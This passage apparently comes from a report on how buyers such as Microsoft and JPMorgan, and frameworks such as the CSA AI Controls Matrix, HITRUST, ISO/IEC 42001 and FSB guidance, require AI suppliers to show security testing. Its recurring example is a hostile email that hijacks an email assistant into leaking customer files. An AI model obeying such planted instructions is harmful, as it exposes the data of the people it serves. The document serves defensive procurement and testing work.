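The AI section of the new version, Microsoft (2026), still covers some of the same topics. Suppliers must assess security vulnerabilities and keep evidence, including tests. They must also document their protections against jailbreaks and attempts to extract a system's prompt. Their incident plans must state how long it takes to switch off a feature or return to an earlier version of the system. This is useful against prompt injection, because withdrawing the assistant's sending tool may be the only quick way to stop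 an attack.

Microsoft also makes suppliers define acceptable error ranges for each intended use, which is close to requiring a result. But the supplier chooses the ranges, and Microsoft's examples concern ordinary errors such as false positives. A supplier could document a low error rate for an email assistant's spam sorting without measuring how often a hostile email takes control of the assistant.

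Microsoft enforces these rules through its purchasing tools, which check that a supplier's status is green rather than red before a purchase can go ahead, according to its *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026). New suppliers can't start work until they have completed the compliance process, according to the programme's public page, *SSPA*. AI suppliers must attest to their own compliance every year and provide independent assurance. If Microsoft restored the red-teaming requirement and asked for the tester's report, the change could reach all of these suppliers within about a year.

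### JPMorgan's minimum controls

In spring 2025 JPMorgan's chief information security officer, Patrick Opet, published an open letter to the bank's suppliers. He wrote that software delivered as an online service "is quietly enabling cyber attackers" and weakening the global economic system (quoted in Alger, 2025, *JPMorgan Chase & Co. CISO writes open letter to third-party suppliers*). The letter was a public appeal; the bank's formal demands are in its minimum control requirements, which it revised in December 2025.

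JPMorgan Chase's *Supplier Minimum Control Requirements* (2025) adds a requirement for a penetration-testing programme. Suppliers must test the applications, infrastructure and network controls within the programme's scope at defined intervals, using a standardised framework. They must also regularly run "cybersecurity exercises such as red teaming and social engineering". Unlike Microsoft's old rule, this clearly requires tests, but it sets no pass mark. The supplier's stakeholders must review and accept the findings, which may let them accept a flaw instead of fixing it.

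"Red teaming" here also has its older meaning of a simulated attack on a company's people, processes and technology. A supplier could send fake phishing emails to its staff and try to break into its servers without ever testing its AI assistant with a planted instruction. If the bank noticed the omission, it would have some grounds to object, because the introduction to an earlier version, JPMorgan Chase (2022), tells suppliers to apply the controls to "new and emerging technologies".

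The December revision may also have made the timing of tests less suitable for AI. The old wording called for penetration tests before a system went into service and whenever significant changes occurred. The bank says it removed the explicit timing for new systems, and it appears to have removed the rule about significant changes too. That second rule was probably the most useful part for an assistant whose language model might change after ten weeks. Suppliers must still tell the bank in advance about changes that materially affect its services, so the bank could ask for a new test then.

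The table classifies the main requirements from both companies.

| Buyer | What the supplier must do | Kind of demand |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2024 | Show that red-teaming processes exist and vulnerabilities have been addressed | Process |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Document protections against jailbreaks and prompt extraction | Process |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Define acceptable error ranges for each use | Result, but chosen by the supplier and not about attacks |
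| JPMorgan, 2025 | Run penetration tests at defined intervals | Test |
| JPMorgan, 2025 | Regularly run exercises such as red teaming | Test, though not necessarily of the AI product |

### Three frameworks that buyers borrow

Many buyers don't have the staff to write their own AI requirements, so they ask whether a supplier follows a published framework. Three common choices are the AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body; an AI security certification from HITRUST, an American organisation that began in healthcare; and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001.

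The AI Controls Matrix deals most directly with prompt injection. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) cover audits of companies that build products on AI models, such as the maker of the email assistant. One instruction reads: "Confirm that security tests cover AI/ML-specific threat scenarios, such as prompt injection". The auditor should also check that routine penetration tests include AI features, and look for records of test attacks by independent specialists. If the supplier offers a SOC 2 report, the auditor should check whether it covers AI risks.

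Under the guidelines, auditors mostly read policies, logs and red-team reports and don't attack the assistant themselves, so the quality of the evidence depends on whoever ran the tests. Still, the guidelines require more than most buyers' own rules do. The supplier's testing strategy has to include criteria for accepting upgrades and new versions, and the supplier has to run automated security tests as part of its release process. A change of language model should therefore trigger a test. However, the supplier sets the acceptance criteria and could choose a lenient limit on successful injections.

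HITRUST's assessors also work largely from documents, judging by one draft requirement in its catalogue. The supplier must consider at least twice a year whether its training data needs extra protection against tampering and against inputs designed to make a model err, and must implement any measures it decides on. The assessor would examine the supplier's policies and the documents produced by this review.

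That requirement applies only to models that don't generate content, so the email assistant's maker would not have to meet it. A buyer who receives a HITRUST certificate should ask which requirements applied to the supplier's language model and whether any of them involved attacking the finished product.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for managing AI within an organisation. Certification auditors check, for example, whether the company has assigned responsibilities, assessed risks and reviewed its own performance, but they are not required to attempt a prompt injection.

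Microsoft nevertheless accepts this certificate in place of an independent assessment against its AI rules. The supplier still has to attest that it has documented its protections against jailbreaks, but an outsider may never check that statement against Microsoft's specific requirements. This spares suppliers a second assessment but makes Microsoft's independent check less specific.

All three frameworks would be more useful for this purpose if the buyer also requested the latest attack report. For the AI Controls Matrix, this should be easy, because the auditor will already have asked for it.

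### How bank supervision reaches a supplier

A financial regulator usually supervises the bank rather than the start-up that sells it an email assistant. If the assistant leaks customers' files, the regulator will ask the bank why it bought the product and what it knew about the risk, so the bank has a reason to collect evidence from the supplier beforehand. In the EU, DORA's rules on supplier contracts give it another reason.

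Guidance from the Financial Stability Board could spread the pressure more widely. The board's consultation report of June 2026 proposed 12 sound practices for using AI, the last two of which cover cyber and third-party risks, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026). *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (Lai, 2026) reports that the board released its final report in October, also with 12 practices. The practices aren't binding, but the board's members include the authorities that supervise most of the world's large banks.

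The draft can affect the start-up without mentioning it. It describes banks keeping a record of each AI use, which can include test findings and relevant information from outside providers. If the bank bought the assistant, the supplier may be the only one with those findings. The draft also covers systems whose settings the bank can't control or return to an earlier version. For these, the FSB expects the bank's contract to require timely information and other protections from the supplier. A lawyer at the bank could easily turn these two points into a clause requiring test reports and notice of model changes.

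The draft also states that testing should remain independent of the team that develops a system. A bank that followed this recommendation would want the assistant tested by someone other than its developers.

Some banks already do something similar internally. The FSB describes banks that "certify" an AI agent for use within defined limits and record which tools it can access. The limits might allow the email assistant to read and draft mail but not to send it without approval. The bank could then check whether the software enforces those limits.

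AIUC said in its response to the consultation that the proposals were clear as principles but needed examples of the evidence a bank should hold. For important or high-risk uses, it suggested that banks keep the test methods, conditions, acceptance criteria and results, along with any exceptions and their expiry dates. AIUC would profit if banks bought more outside tests, but its list is sensible.

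The main weakness of this approach is that banks decide how much to check based on their own view of the risk. An email assistant can look like a minor office tool, as it does under the EU's AI Act, even if it can open every customer's file. A bank that classes it as low-risk may ask the supplier for very little.

Banks are also developing shared ways to question suppliers. The trade-finance association ITFA (2025) has proposed a framework for banks and technology vendors that includes an impact questionnaire and an overview of requirements for AI vendors. In Singapore, a consortium convened by the central bank published an AI risk toolkit in March 2026. Shared documents save suppliers from answering every bank separately, but if a popular questionnaire omits prompt injection, many banks may not ask about it.

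### Who pays when the supplier's liability is capped

Customers have a financial reason to want security tests, as well as a regulatory one. When a supplier caps its liability at around 12 months' fees, as OpenAI does, the customer bears most of any large loss.

Suppose a bank pays $200,000 a year for an AI email assistant, and a prompt injection leaks files, costing the bank $5 million. If the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees, the supplier owes at most $200,000 and the bank bears at least $4.8 million.

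The bank therefore has a stronger financial reason than the supplier to pay for a test. If the chance of such a leak is 2% a year, the bank's expected loss is $96,000 a year and the supplier's is $4,000. If a $30,000 test leads to changes that halve the risk, the bank saves an average of $48,000 a year, while the supplier saves $2,000 a year in liability to that bank. On these invented figures, the bank should be willing to pay for the test, but the supplier would need another reason, such as keeping the bank as a customer.

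The supplier's other customers would benefit from the same changes. If 20 similar banks used the assistant, together they would save $960,000 a year, but each might prefer to let another pay for the test. The banks could split the cost of one test, or the supplier could commission it and give them all the report. A shared test covers only the parts of the product the banks have in common, so a bank that connects the assistant to its own payment system still has to test that connection.

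A customer could also negotiate a higher cap on the supplier's liability for data leaks. The supplier would then have more money at risk and could choose the cheapest way to reduce that risk, such as testing the assistant or restricting its tools. The supplier's insurer would also have more reason to ask questions. But a higher cap is worth little if the supplier has neither insurance nor enough money to pay, so the customer is probably better off insisting on the test when the supplier is a small start-up.

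### What a buyer can demand from whom

A start-up may need one large customer so much that it will accept a demanding clause. Microsoft's purchasing block works because suppliers want to sell to Microsoft. A leading model developer has many customers willing to accept its standard terms, so even a big company will seldom persuade it to run a custom test or accept much more liability.

JPMorgan requires suppliers to make sure their subcontractors meet the applicable minimum controls. If this requirement covers the company whose model powers the start-up's assistant, the start-up has to get security evidence from a much larger business that has little reason to negotiate with it. It may have to rely on whatever the model's developer publishes.

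Published results can still help, and the FSB includes developers' system cards among the information a bank can keep on file. Anthropic's cards contain detailed results from prompt injection tests, which is more than many small suppliers could provide under a contract. But the developer chooses which attacks to run and which figures to publish, and it hasn't tested the start-up's tools or the bank's permissions.

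There seems to be no reliable independent figure for how many AI sales stall or fall through because the supplier lacks a test report. Surveys by firms that sell tests are weak evidence, because those firms have an interest in making the number look large. Under Microsoft's rules, a supplier can lose business over missing compliance documents, but since March 2026 those documents no longer have to include proof of a red-teaming process.

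A buyer that can't get a security test from the supplier may be able to run one on its own installation, if the contract allows it. It can set up the assistant with dummy files, send it hostile emails and check what data leaves the system. The buyer can also withhold the assistant's permission to send email, without needing the supplier's agreement, until the results are satisfactory.
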